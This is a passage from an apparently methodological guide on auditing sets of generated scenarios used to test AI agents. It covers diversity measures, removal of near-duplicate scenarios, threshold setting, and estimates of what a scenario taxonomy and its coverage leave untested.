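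These problems are manageable if the auditor treats the score as a comparison and keeps everything except the scenarios the same:

1. Fix the representation, the similarity function and the orders before scoring any set.
2. Remove invalid scenarios from every set, and report how many there were.
3. Compare equal numbers. If one set has 160 valid scenarios and another has 100, draw 80 at random from each, without replacement, and score those.
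4. Repeat the draw several hundred times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The usual bootstrap, which draws with replacement, is unsuitable here because it fills more than a third of each sample with copies, and copies lower the score. If the generator wrote variations on base scenarios, as Bloom does, draw whole families of variations rather than single scenarios.
5. Score a paraphrase-only control. Take one valid scenario, have a model retell it 80 times without changing any fact that matters to the test, and check a sample of the retellings by hand. The control's score shows how much the wording alone contributes.
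6. Score a human-written reference set. Give several people the generator's brief, and ask for scenarios with the same fields and about the same length.

Suppose the control scores 3, the generated set 9 and the human-written set 20. The generated scenarios then differ in more than wording, but they vary less than the ones people wrote from the same brief. If the generated set had scored 4, wording could account for most of its apparent variety.

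A model's set can be more diverse than the human-written set. The human-written set's score can also overstate how much its content varies, because its writers have different prose styles and an embedding picks up style as well as content. Having one model rewrite both sets in the same plain form reduces this effect, but the auditor must check that the rewriting has not changed any facts.

A second control, worth the small extra effort, is a set of five scenarios that people have labelled as different tests, each retold 16 times. If this set scores little higher than the 80 retellings of a single scenario, the representation does not capture the differences that matter, and its scores for the real sets are of little use.

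### Newer measures

Su and colleagues collected 21 embedding-based measures and tested whether each rises when diversity does. They separately varied the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items fall into them, and how different the categories are from one another. In the market set, these would be the five kinds of disturbance, their shares, which range from 1% to 70%, and how different, say, a shortage is from a fraud. Some test sets were simulated vectors and others were texts on Wikipedia topics. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three components, and the best overall was Graph Entropy, which summarizes a network built over the embeddings. But each test set held 10,000 items in 10 to 50 categories, so the ranking may not hold for a hundred long scenarios about one market.

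Progressive conditional surprise does without embeddings. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, have a base model process the texts one after another and record how improbable it finds each one. If the earlier texts make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. The surprise of a text is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, divided by its length in bytes. The team averages over random orderings, and aₙ is the surprise of the last of n texts given all the others. The final score is

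D = C × aₙ

The coherence term C is 2^(−h), where h is the texts' average surprise, in bits per byte, when the model processes each one alone. It should keep random noise, which is always surprising, from scoring as diverse. Suppose h is 1.2 for a set of market scenarios, so C is 0.44. If the last scenario's surprise is still 1.2 bits per byte when the model processes it after all the others, the score is 0.52. If it has dropped to 0.4, the score is 0.17.

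In principle, the method can pick up any pattern that a language model can learn from examples, including a plot that recurs under different names. The coherence term does not always work, though. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, pure noise correctly scored low, at 0.05, but scrambled texts on several themes scored higher (0.29) than coherent ones (0.19). Khoriaty and colleagues think the model recognized the template the scrambled texts shared. Scores from different base models are not comparable, and text length affects this method too. In one experiment, the team cut the answers to each prompt to a common length and had to drop 111 of 300 prompts because the cut answers would have been too short.

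PLDiv, by Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, measures how far apart the separate clusters in a set lie. Imagine linking all scenarios whose distance is below some threshold, then raising the threshold until everything is connected. PLDiv records the distance at which each group merges with another. In its basic version, the result is a quarter of the sum of squared link lengths in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the scenarios:

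PLDiv = ¼ Σ w²

An exact copy adds a link of length 0, so it leaves PLDiv unchanged. In the market example, with a distance of 1 between kinds, four links connect the five kinds and PLDiv is 1. It would also be 1 if each kind had 20 scenarios. Unlike the Vendi score, PLDiv is therefore not affected by shortages making up 70% of the set. It is also not an effective number, so its value is only meaningful when compared with the value for another set of the same size.

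Ba and colleagues tested PLDiv on sets of 400 instructions for language models. They replaced up to 75% of the instructions with close neighbours of those that remained. PLDiv tracked the share of instructions left unchanged more closely than the Vendi score and the other measures they tried. This is encouraging for detecting near-duplicates, but they chose the neighbours by embedding similarity, so the experiment shows that PLDiv responds when embeddings are close together. It doesn't establish whether scenarios with similar embeddings test the same thing.

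### Agreement with human judgement

The most favourable figure for the Vendi score comes from *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which had people compare the diversity of sets of proposals written by groups of AI agents. The score's ranking matched the majority judgement in 87% of cases, more often than the other automatic measures in the study. The annotators also confirmed that every set was coherent and on topic, so the figure does not cover sets that contain nonsense.

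Khoriaty and colleagues used an older benchmark by Tevet and Berant, in which each set consists of five short texts written by crowd workers. In much of it, a worker wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should separate the varied sets from the paraphrased ones. With the best possible cut-off, a score based on sentence embeddings classified 76 to 90% of the sets correctly, depending on the task. Progressive conditional surprise did worse on all nine tasks, with a best result of 85%, even though the team had chosen the formula after seeing results on this benchmark.

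PLDiv tracked people's diversity ratings well for dialogue replies and short completions, but less well for story endings. Ba and colleagues traced the difference to exact repetition, which occurred in 58% of the story sets. People gave lower ratings to sets with repeated endings, but exact copies don't affect PLDiv, though they do affect the Vendi score. After the team removed the copies, PLDiv agreed better with people's ratings.

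Human ratings are an imperfect standard, however. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) cites evidence that people confuse the quality of texts with their variety, and uses a language model's ratings instead, but these have errors of their own. Some agreement figures also leave out the hard cases. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), which tests Vendi scores on pictures, excludes pairs of sets that people found equally diverse.

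The text benchmarks use five or ten short texts at a time because people can't hold many more in mind. An auditor with 160 scenarios of several paragraphs each is well outside that range, but can run a small version of the same test by drawing random groups of eight scenarios, picking pairs of groups with clearly different scores, and asking people who know the purpose of the test which group in each pair contains more different situations. If they choose the higher-scoring group only about half the time, the score isn't measuring the variety the developer needs.

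## Finding and removing near-duplicate scenarios

An auditor can search a set for near-duplicates in three passes, ordered from least to most compute. The first finds exact copies, the second finds scenarios that share most of their words, and the third finds scenarios whose embeddings lie close together.

### Exact copies and shared wording

A program can find exact copies by looking for texts with the same checksum, a short code computed from every character in a text. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that the makers of MINT-1T, a large dataset, removed exact duplicates this way. Changing a single letter changes the checksum, so converting everything to lower case and replacing the names of people and companies with placeholders first helps. Scenarios that differ only in the seller's name then count as exact copies.

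The second pass measures shared wording. A program lists every run of three consecutive words in each text and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of runs, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance from the driving tests. The first grain scenario, in which market rules permit buying from an unlicensed seller, has 46 such runs. Changing "permit" to "forbid" replaces three of them, so the two versions share 43 of their 49 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.88. Marta's story about the wet barn shares no runs with the first scenario and scores 0. A filter on shared wording would therefore delete the "forbid" version, which is a new test, and keep Marta's story, which repeats the first scenario's test.

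In a large collection, comparing every pair of texts takes too long. MinHash, which *SEDD* (2025) describes as a standard approach to finding approximate duplicates, replaces each text with a short list of numbers:

1. A hash function gives every run of words a number that is effectively random, and the program records the smallest number in each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity.
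2. The program repeats this with, say, 128 different hash functions. The share of functions on which two texts agree is an estimate of their similarity J. For the two grain scenarios, the standard error is about 0.03.
3. To avoid comparing all pairs, the program splits the 128 numbers into 16 bands of eight and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶, which is 99.9% for a similarity of 0.88 and 6% for a similarity of 0.5.

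With 100 scenarios none of this is necessary, because a computer can calculate all 4,950 similarities directly.

Matching by word overlap works poorly on generated texts, because a generator often reuses a sentence pattern and changes one detail. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which used language models to write prompts for an image-generation training dataset, rejected MinHash because it would have removed prompts that shared a template even when their meanings differed. In a scenario set, high word overlap is a good reason to review a pair, but it doesn't by itself justify deleting one of them.

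### SemDeDup

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, developed the best-known method for the third pass. They wanted to shrink training datasets by removing items with nearly the same content:

1. Embed every item with a pretrained model.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k centres.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
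4. Treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates, and keep one item from each group of duplicates. By default this is the item least similar to the cluster's centre.

Comparing all pairs among 440 million images would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. Grouping the images into 50,000 clusters and comparing only within clusters reduces this to about 5 × 10¹², but misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. Abbas and colleagues estimate that the method found 88 to 95% of the duplicates, depending on the number of clusters and the threshold. For a few hundred scenarios, it is better to skip the clustering and compare every pair.

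In the main experiment, the team trained CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the full image collection and on reduced versions. With all the data, it correctly classified 68.7% of images in a standard test. Removing 37% of the data made no real difference, and removing half lowered the score to 68.3%. Removing only 40%, but at random, lowered it to 66.1%. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) re-implemented the method to cut a similar collection to 199 million images and also found a negligible loss.

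The gains on web text were smaller, a 10 to 15% reduction in computing, partly because many repeated passages had already been removed from that dataset. Some of the duplicates were template texts that differed only in a name or a place, as careless scenario variations do.

Developers still use the method. NVIDIA documents it as a standard step in its data-preparation software, and *Fine-T2I* used a two-stage version that left about 5.6 million generated prompts. But all these developers were preparing training data, where deleting a rare variation does little harm. Deleting one from a test set can remove the only scenario in which an agent fails.

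The auditor should also compare test sets with the training data. *SEDD* warns that near-duplicates of training documents in the test set inflate scores. If a developer has trained an agent on earlier scenarios from the same generator, the auditor should use all three passes to compare the old set with the new one.

### Setting the threshold from labelled pairs

*Fine-T2I* treats prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. *IronViT* (2026) uses 0.85 for images, and *CuraWeb* (2026), on web text, gives 0.95 as an example of the usual fixed cut-off. An auditor can't rely on a threshold from another study without checking it, because the same threshold is strict with one embedding model and lenient with another. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, had GPT-5-mini propose 1,000 ideas for sustainable packaging in 200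 separate batches. They counted an idea from the last 50 batches as a repeat if its similarity to one from the first 50 exceeded 0.85. With one embedding model, 4% of the late ideas were repeats, and with another, 0.8% were.

Abbas and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the dataset had the size they wanted, and *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) did the same. This makes sense when a training budget limits the dataset's size, but in an audit it would set the number of duplicates before anyone had looked for them.

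The alternative is to set the threshold from pairs that people have labelled "same" or "different" under the written definition. Two figures matter. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are the same test, and recall is the share of all same-test pairs that the threshold flags. In this invented example, 200 of the 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 scenarios are the same test:

| Threshold (invented data) | Pairs flagged | Of these, same test | Precision | Recall |
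|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 58 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 128 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 460 | 188 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

The balanced sample used to choose a representation is unsuitable for estimating precision, because precision depends on the share of pairs that are "same". That share is half in the balanced sample and 4% in this set. It is better to divide the set's own pairs into bands by similarity, label perhaps 50 from each band, and scale each band's results up to its full number of pairs.

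Recall remains much less certain than precision. In the example, 4,490 pairs score below 0.80. If the auditor labels 50 of them and all are different, the 95% interval for the share of "same" pairs still reaches 7%, or about 320 missed pairs. The auditor can partly make up for this by retelling some scenarios in new words and checking how many retellings score above the threshold.

No threshold in the table is good enough for automatic deletion. At 0.80 most of the flagged pairs are different tests, while at 0.95 most of the repeats stay in. I would prefer to use two thresholds, treating pairs above 0.95 as probable duplicates, having someone read the 400 pairs between 0.80 and 0.95, and leaving the rest alone.

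*CuraWeb* also avoids a single hard cut-off, which deletes too much near the boundary. Instead, it uses a weighted vote for texts with similarities between 0.90 and 1.

The auditor shouldn't use the same threshold to remove duplicates and to check for remaining ones. Lingo and Chhajer report 0% repeats for every method that filtered ideas at a threshold of 0.85, but they also counted repeats at 0.85, so with the same embeddings the filter guarantees that result.

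### Chains and survivors

Similarity does not carry over from pair to pair. Suppose scenario A has a shortfall of 60 sacks, B one of 35 and C one of 10. A and B are similar enough to count as duplicates, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. In A the agent must find another seller, while in C it can cover the gap from its reserves. The number of scenarios left depends on the rule for deleting and on the order in which the program reads them:

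| Rule | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link all matches and keep the first of each group | A | B | A |
| Drop a scenario that matches any earlier one | A | B | A and C |
| Drop a scenario that matches an earlier survivor | A and C | B | A and C |

The published pseudo-code for SemDeDup follows the second rule. Suppose it processes scenarios A, B and C in that order, where B resembles A and C resembles B, but C does not resemble A. It deletes B, then deletes C for resembling B, even though B is already gone. With long chains, this can remove scenarios that have nothing similar left in the set. The third rule avoids this problem because every scenario it deletes resembles one that remains. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the third rule to count distinct answers in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*.

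Another option is complete linkage, which *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets* (2019) applies to images. This method measures how similar two groups are by their least similar pair of members, one from each group. If the program stops merging at the duplicate threshold, two scenarios less similar than the threshold can never end up in the same group.

For training data, it hardly matters which near-duplicate is kept. Abbas and colleagues kept the least typical item, the most typical or a random one from each group, and CLIP's accuracy stayed between 66.7 and 66.9%. In a test set, the choice changes the result if the agent passes one near-duplicate and fails another, so the auditor should choose the rule before running the agent. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) kept the video with the highest resolution from each group of duplicates. For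 scenarios, the equivalent is to keep the clearest valid version. Repeating the deletion in several random orders shows how much the final count depends on the order.

### Classifiers and language models as judges

An auditor can have a model judge whether two scenarios are equivalent instead of relying on a similarity threshold. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this for answers to open-ended requests. It counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names are therefore equivalent.

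The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this definition, trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 100. The classifier agreed with the human label on 79% of the test pairs, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.811. The paper's appendix gives the accuracy as 71%, but on 100 pairs only 79% fits that F1 score. The classifier separated the pairs better than BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. When Liu and colleagues tested the same classifier on 100 pairs from another dataset, its accuracy was 88% and its F1 score was 0.735.

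Zhang and colleagues count distinct answers by sorting them into classes one at a time. They compare each new answer with a randomly chosen member of each existing class, put it in the first class that matches, and start a new class if none does. They call the number of classes among k answers distinct_k. With ten answers per prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 classes and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.0.

Small error rates add up in this procedure. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls two different scenarios equivalent 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. If a new scenario is compared with 20 existing classes, the chance of at least one false match is 64%. The count of distinct scenarios will therefore level off even if the generator never repeats itself. This problem is small for a set of ten short answers but can be large for a set of a hundred scenarios.

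A language model can do the same job without training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a prompt for judging whether a second response would give the reader substantially new information. For maths solutions, the paper instead uses a trained classifier, which was right on 89% of 200 held-out examples. That accuracy does not carry over to market scenarios, so an auditor should put the test's own definition of a difference in the prompt and measure the judge's errors on labelled pairs. To save money, the judge can read only the pairs that embeddings place fairly close together. In the invented example, it would read the 460 pairs with similarity above 0.80 instead of all 4,950, but would miss 12 repeats.

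### When further generation stops paying

Once there is a rule for counting distinct scenarios, the auditor can plot that count against the number generated. The curve rises steeply at first and flattens as the generator repeats itself. In another invented example, only valid scenarios count:

| Scenarios generated | Distinct scenarios | New in the last 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 32 |
| 100 | 46 | 14 |
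| 150 | 53 | 7 |
| 200 | 56 | 3 |

If checking a scenario takes five minutes, the checking takes about eight minutes per distinct scenario in the first batch and about 83 minutes per new scenario in the last. By then, a person could probably write a new one faster.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a similar answer without a plot. It is the number of situations that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of scenarios generated. If 10 of the 56 situations occurred exactly once in 200 scenarios, the chance that the next scenario has a new situation is about 5%.

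Where the curve flattens depends on the subject. Lingo and Chhajer used the same model and the same number of batches for three tasks, without showing the model any earlier output. In the late batches, repeats made up 4% of the packaging ideas, 8.4% of the writing prompts and 34% of the exam questions. They also report that the packaging ideas stopped forming new clusters after about 60 batches. This is weaker evidence, because three runs of the same procedure ended with 2, 14 and 17 clusters.

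A high count of distinct items is of little use if the items are poor. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from 23 models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 24 to 27 distinct answers, with an average quality of 4.4 to 5.0 out of 10. OLMo-2-1B, a tiny open model, gave 43 distinct answers, but its average quality was 3.0.

A flat curve also doesn't mean the set is complete. If a generator produced the five market disturbances at the rates in the original table, 50 scenarios would contain 4.3 kinds on average and 100 would contain 4.6. The curve would look nearly flat, but there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 scenarios included a breakdown of the recording system. Changing the prompt, for example by including the earlier scenarios, may make the curve rise again.

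### Minimal pairs, failure rates and missing situations

A "permit" scenario and its "forbid" counterpart form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in one decisive fact. Deduplication is likely to delete one of them. Raising the similarity threshold does little to prevent this, because embeddings often place an instruction and its reversal very close together. It is safer to extract the decisive facts from each scenario first and block merges between scenarios whose facts differ.

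Deleting repeats also changes the failure rate, which depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose the 70 shortages in the market set turn out to be three situations, and the other 30 scenarios contain no repeats. Shortages then fall from 70% of the set to 9%. If the agent still fails 10 tests, its failure rate rises from 10% to 30% because the set now has only 33 scenarios, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. An auditor should record which scenarios each remaining one replaced and report failures separately for each kind of disturbance, so that anyone who knows how common each kind really is can weight the results accordingly.

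The 33 remaining scenarios have the same gaps as the original 100, because comparing existing scenarios with each other cannot reveal that a scenario is missing.

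## Checking coverage against a taxonomy of scenarios

To find missing scenarios, an auditor needs a list of what the set should contain, preferably written before anyone looks at the set. A taxonomy is this kind of list, organized by attributes such as the agent's role and the kind of disturbance. Each combination of attribute values is a taxonomy cell, and coverage is the share of cells that hold at least a stated number of valid scenarios.

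There is no standard taxonomy for checking coverage. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough, and that developers rely on project-specific judgements.

### Building the taxonomy

Six attributes describe most of what a multi-agent scenario fixes. For the market, they might look like this:

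| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Role of the tested agent | Buyer, seller, broker, auctioneer |
| Incentives | Honest trading pays best; breaking a rule would benefit the client; a commission sets the agent against the client |
| Disturbance | Shortage, misdescribed goods, unpaid bill, price-fixing, breakdown of the recording system |
| Communication | Bids only, public messages, private messages |
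| Scale | 3, 30 or 300 agents |
| Way of failing | Breaks a rule, loses money, reveals a secret, passes on another agent's error |

"Way of failing" means the failure that the scenario gives the agent a chance to commit, which the auditor identifies from the scenario's text. If it meant what the agent did wrong in the run, the taxonomy would change with every agent.

Published lists can supply some of the values. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort agents' actions into 12 classes in the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, from reading records to moving money and creating further agents. They also point out that several agents can together do what none is allowed to do alone, for example when one retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. A taxonomy that records only a single agent's role has no cell for this. For types of failure,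 Huo and colleagues point to MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent runs, and MAS-FIRE, a taxonomy of faults in multi-agent systems.

Crossing all six attributes gives 2,160 cells, far more than most developers could fill. It is better to cross only the attributes that are likely to interact and check the others separately. Crossing the first four gives 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 cells.

Some of these cells are impossible. Sellers can't secretly agree on a price without a private channel, so price-fixing rules out "bids only" and "public messages". That removes 24 cells and leaves 156. Each exclusion raises the coverage figure by shrinking the denominator, so the auditor should record a reason for it. The record should also separate impossible cells from cells that the simulator can't represent. If the simulator can't run a scenario with 300 agents, the developer still doesn't know how the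 agent behaves in one.

### Assigning scenarios to cells

A person can sort a hundred scenarios by hand. For larger sets, a language model can choose a value for each attribute from a fixed list with written definitions. *AgentRx* (2026), which sorts agents' failures into categories, adds a handwritten checklist of a few yes-or-no questions about each category, which the judge model must answer before it picks one. For misdescribed goods, a question could be "Did the seller state something false about the goods before the sale?"

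If the model gets each of four attributes right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it puts only 81% of scenarios in the right cell. These errors tend to inflate coverage, because one misplaced scenario can make an empty cell look covered.

The auditor should therefore have two people label a sample, following the same procedure as for pairs of scenarios, and settle their differences. The auditor then compares the model's labels with theirs for each attribute. It is better to draw a few scenarios from every occupied cell, because a random sample would consist mostly of shortages. Someone should also read every scenario that is alone in its cell, since coverage depends most on these.

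Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models that share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong label. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds a taxonomy of failures from records of agent runs. The pipeline accepts a draft only if several model annotators, working separately on new records, reach an average Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects agreement for chance. This is a sensible test of whether the definitions are clear.

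### Cell coverage and evenness

Cell coverage depends on k, the number of valid scenarios a cell must hold before it counts as covered:

coverage(k) = (possible cells with at least k valid scenarios) / (possible cells)

Suppose a coarser taxonomy has 40 possible cells, and a set of 100 valid scenarios reaches 24 of them. Nine of these cells hold one scenario and four hold two. Coverage is 60% if a cell needs only one scenario to count (k = 1), but 28% if it needs three (k = 3). The right k depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If the agent passes every scenario in a cell, the 95% interval for its failure rate there extends to 97.5% with one scenario, 71% with three and 31% with ten.

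Coverage does not show how unevenly the scenarios fall across the cells. A common measure of evenness divides the Shannon entropy of the cells' shares by its maximum:

E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K

Here pᵢ is the share of scenarios in cell i and K is the number of possible cells. E is 1 if every cell has the same number of scenarios and 0 if one cell has them all. The original market set covers all five kinds of disturbance, but its evenness is only 0.58 because 70 of its scenarios are about shortages. A developer may have good reasons for an uneven set, such as wanting more tests of the most serious failures, but the measure is useful for catching unintended unevenness.

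### Covering every pair of values

Filling 180 cells takes at least 180 scenarios. Software testers often settle for less and require only that every pair of values from different attributes appears together somewhere:

pairwise coverage = (possible value pairs found in at least one valid scenario) / (possible value pairs)

Before excluding the impossible cells, the four attributes have 4×3 + 4×5 + 4×3 + 3×5 + 3×3 + 5×3 = 83 such pairs. Each scenario contains six of them, one for each pair of attributes. Covering all 83 takes at least 20 scenarios, because there are 20 combinations of role and disturbance and each scenario contains only one.

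Twenty scenarios are also enough to cover all 83 pairs. One way to do this is to number the roles r from 0 to 3, the disturbances d from 0 to 4, and the three incentives and three kinds of communication from 0 to 2. Each combination of role and disturbance gets one scenario. Its incentive is the remainder when d + r is divided by 3, and its kind of communication is the remainder when d + 2r is divided by 3. If price-fixing always comes with private messages, the same 20 scenarios cover the 81 pairs that remain possible. Twenty scenarios with values drawn uniformly at random would cover about 63 of the 83 pairs.

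Testers call such a set a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists programs that construct covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. A developer can have the generator write a scenario for each row of the array, which is a form of constrained sampling.

Complete pairwise coverage still leaves most combinations of three values untested. The four attributes have 201 such combinations, and 20 scenarios cover at most 80 of them. An agent that fails only when it is a broker, earns a commission and faces a breakdown could easily pass all 20.

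The guarantee also depends on how the auditor divides scenarios into attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If role and communication formed a single attribute with 12 values, covering its pairs with the five disturbances would take 60 scenarios rather than 20. Readers therefore need the list of attributes to interpret a report of "100% pairwise coverage".

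### Estimating what sampling has missed

Sixteen of the 40 cells in the earlier example are empty. The generator may write such scenarios rarely, in which case a larger sample would include some, or it may never write them. Two statistical estimates, both based on the cells that came up only once or twice, help with this question.

The first is the Good–Turing estimate, applied here to cells rather than situations:

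P(new cell) ≈ f₁ / n

With nine cells seen exactly once (f₁) and 100 scenarios (n), the estimate is 9%. Exactly nine of the 100 scenarios fall in a cell that none of the other 99 occupies, so about 9% of new draws should land in a cell not seen before. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at the Bletchley Park codebreaking centre. In simulations with 100 categories, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely tracked the true probability.

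With 100 scenarios, a standard approximation gives a wide 95% interval, from about 1% to 17%. Putting one scenario in the wrong cell can also change the estimate by up to 2/n, or two percentage points here.

The second estimate, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the number of cells the generator can reach. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine learning systems in use, credits the bound to a 1984 paper by Chao. If d is the number of cells seen and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice,

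Chao1 = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, this is 24 + 81/8, or about 34. The formula comes from an inequality. If cell i turns up λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size, the expected numbers of cells seen zero times, once and twice are roughly

f₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), f₁ = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ), f₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so the number of unseen cells is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal only if all cells are equally likely. Because the generator favours some cells over others, the bound of 34 is probably too low. The bound is also sensitive to small counts, and a common correction for small samples reduces it to 31.

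Together, the estimates suggest that the generator can reach at least ten of the 16 empty cells, and that all the empty cells it can reach share about 9% of its probability. If ten cells split that equally, each has a 0.9% chance per scenario, and getting a particular one with 95% probability would take about 330 more scenarios. Asking the generator for that cell directly would take far fewer scenarios. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) warns that the standard prediction of how many new categories further sampling will reveal can become unstable once the additional sample is larger than the original one.

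Böhme (2018) brought these methods to software testing. *STADS* compares a fuzzer, a program that tests software with automatically generated inputs, to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is like an individual insect, and its species could be the path it takes through the program. If a fuzzer has found no bug, the estimated probability that the next input belongs to a new species is also an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a detectable bug. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

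Böhme also distinguishes inputs that belong to one species from inputs that belong to several. A scenario falls in one cell but contains six value pairs. The formulas above therefore apply to cells, but an auditor who wants to estimate unseen pairs needs the version for inputs that belong to several species.

### Independence, and what the generator never writes

Both estimates assume that the scenarios are independent draws from a generator that doesn't change. Many scenario sets break this assumption. For example, a set of 100 scenarios made in Bloom's way might contain 20 base scenarios and four variations of each. If every variation falls in the same cell as its base scenario, no cell holds exactly one scenario, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0%, however many cells remain unseen. The auditor should count only the 20 base scenarios. If 16 of them are alone in their cells, the estimate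 is 80%.

The order of the scenarios can also distort the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which tracks the estimate as a sample of model outputs grows, found that it could even rise when outputs with the same framing arrived in groups. The paper corrected for this by averaging over 150 random orderings. It also notes that counting paraphrases as separate items inflates f₁. Deduplication has a similar effect because it removes the repeats the estimate relies on, so the auditor should use the generator's raw output.

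AFL's inputs aren't independent either, since the fuzzer uses earlier results to choose new ones, but the estimates still worked in Böhme's experiments. This is somewhat reassuring, though those runs lasted months and a scenario set may contain only a few hundred texts.

Even with independent draws, neither estimate covers situations that the generator never writes. In the market set, only the breakdown occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate for a new kind of disturbance is 1%. This generator has zero probability of writing about a regulator who halts trading, so that disturbance does not affect f₁ or f₂. Severe mode collapse makes the estimates look better. If a generator wrote only about shortages, no cell would be rare, and the estimated chance of a new kind would be 0%.

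### A test against written rules

Finding such gaps requires a list that doesn't depend on the generator's output. *REGATTA* (Luong and Sanyal, 2026) used a checklist of 125 requirements for AI agents in regulated industries, with 25 for each of five areas: fintech, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. One requirement is to report cash transactions above $10,000.

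Three generators (Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B) each wrote 60 suites of 30 scenarios. These were three suites for every combination of area and prompting strategy, which makes 180 suites and 5,400 scenarios in all. The four strategies were:

1. a prompt with minimal context
2. a matrix of personas
3. passages retrieved from unstructured text about the field
4. an ontology, meaning a structured description of the field's concepts

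Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each scenario tested each requirement.

On average, a suite covered 34% of its requirements, or eight to nine out of 25. More than 90% of suites covered the five easiest requirements, and fewer than a quarter covered the 60 hardest. No suite covered any of the 22 hardest, which concerned consumer disclosures (such as a loan's annual percentage rate), financial ratios that banks must maintain, and administrative duties. All the strategies covered the core rules on money laundering and privacy.

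Each of the 22 requirements could have appeared in any of 36 suites, or 1,080 scenarios. Average coverage differed by 14 to 16 percentage points between the best and worst strategies, but no strategy covered any of the 22. Generating more scenarios by the same methods would probably be an inefficient way to fill these gaps.

There is good evidence that the gaps are real. A financial expert who didn't know the judge's verdicts checked 25 cases in which the judge had found a requirement uncovered, and agreed with the judge on all 25. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, was stricter and put average coverage at 25%, but it ranked the requirements by difficulty in nearly the same order. The expert didn't check any cases that the first judge had counted as covered, so that judge's figure of 34% may be too high.

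The checklist is less reliable. When Luong and Sanyal audited it against primary sources, they found that 24 of the 125 items misstated the rule in force and another 46 had outdated or incorrect citations. Only 24 items passed, and no person had reviewed those. The results therefore describe coverage of the checklist as written, not of the law.

The same suites scored much higher when Luong and Sanyal used a coarser list of six categories of adversarial scenario. Suites from two of the three generators covered nearly all six under every strategy. Merging cells can raise a coverage figure, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same taxonomy.

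A covered cell may also contain a test that doesn't work. Luong and Sanyal wrote faults into an agent's instructions, such as a reporting threshold of $15,000 instead of $10,000. The judge first predicted from the scenario texts which faults each suite would expose, and then assessed the agent's responses. For faults that left the agent open to manipulation, it predicted that Claude's suites would expose the fault in 67% of cases, but they did so in 20%. For calculation errors, the predicted rate was 20% and the actual rate was 38%, because these errors also appeared in answers to unrelated scenarios. Luong and Sanyal did not test an unmodified agent for comparison, so other weaknesses may have caused some of these failures. Still, an auditor should check a sample of runs to see whether the scenarios in a cell create the situation the cell describes.

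### Coverage of tools, paths and states

A specification of an agent's tools is another ready-made list for checking coverage. Agent Seer (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) writes scenarios from specifications in the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing tools to AI agents. The team tried it on seven specifications. In the six with 14 to 56 tools, every tool appeared in at least one scenario. In the seventh, for the drawing program Illustrator, only 36 of 64 tools (56%) did.

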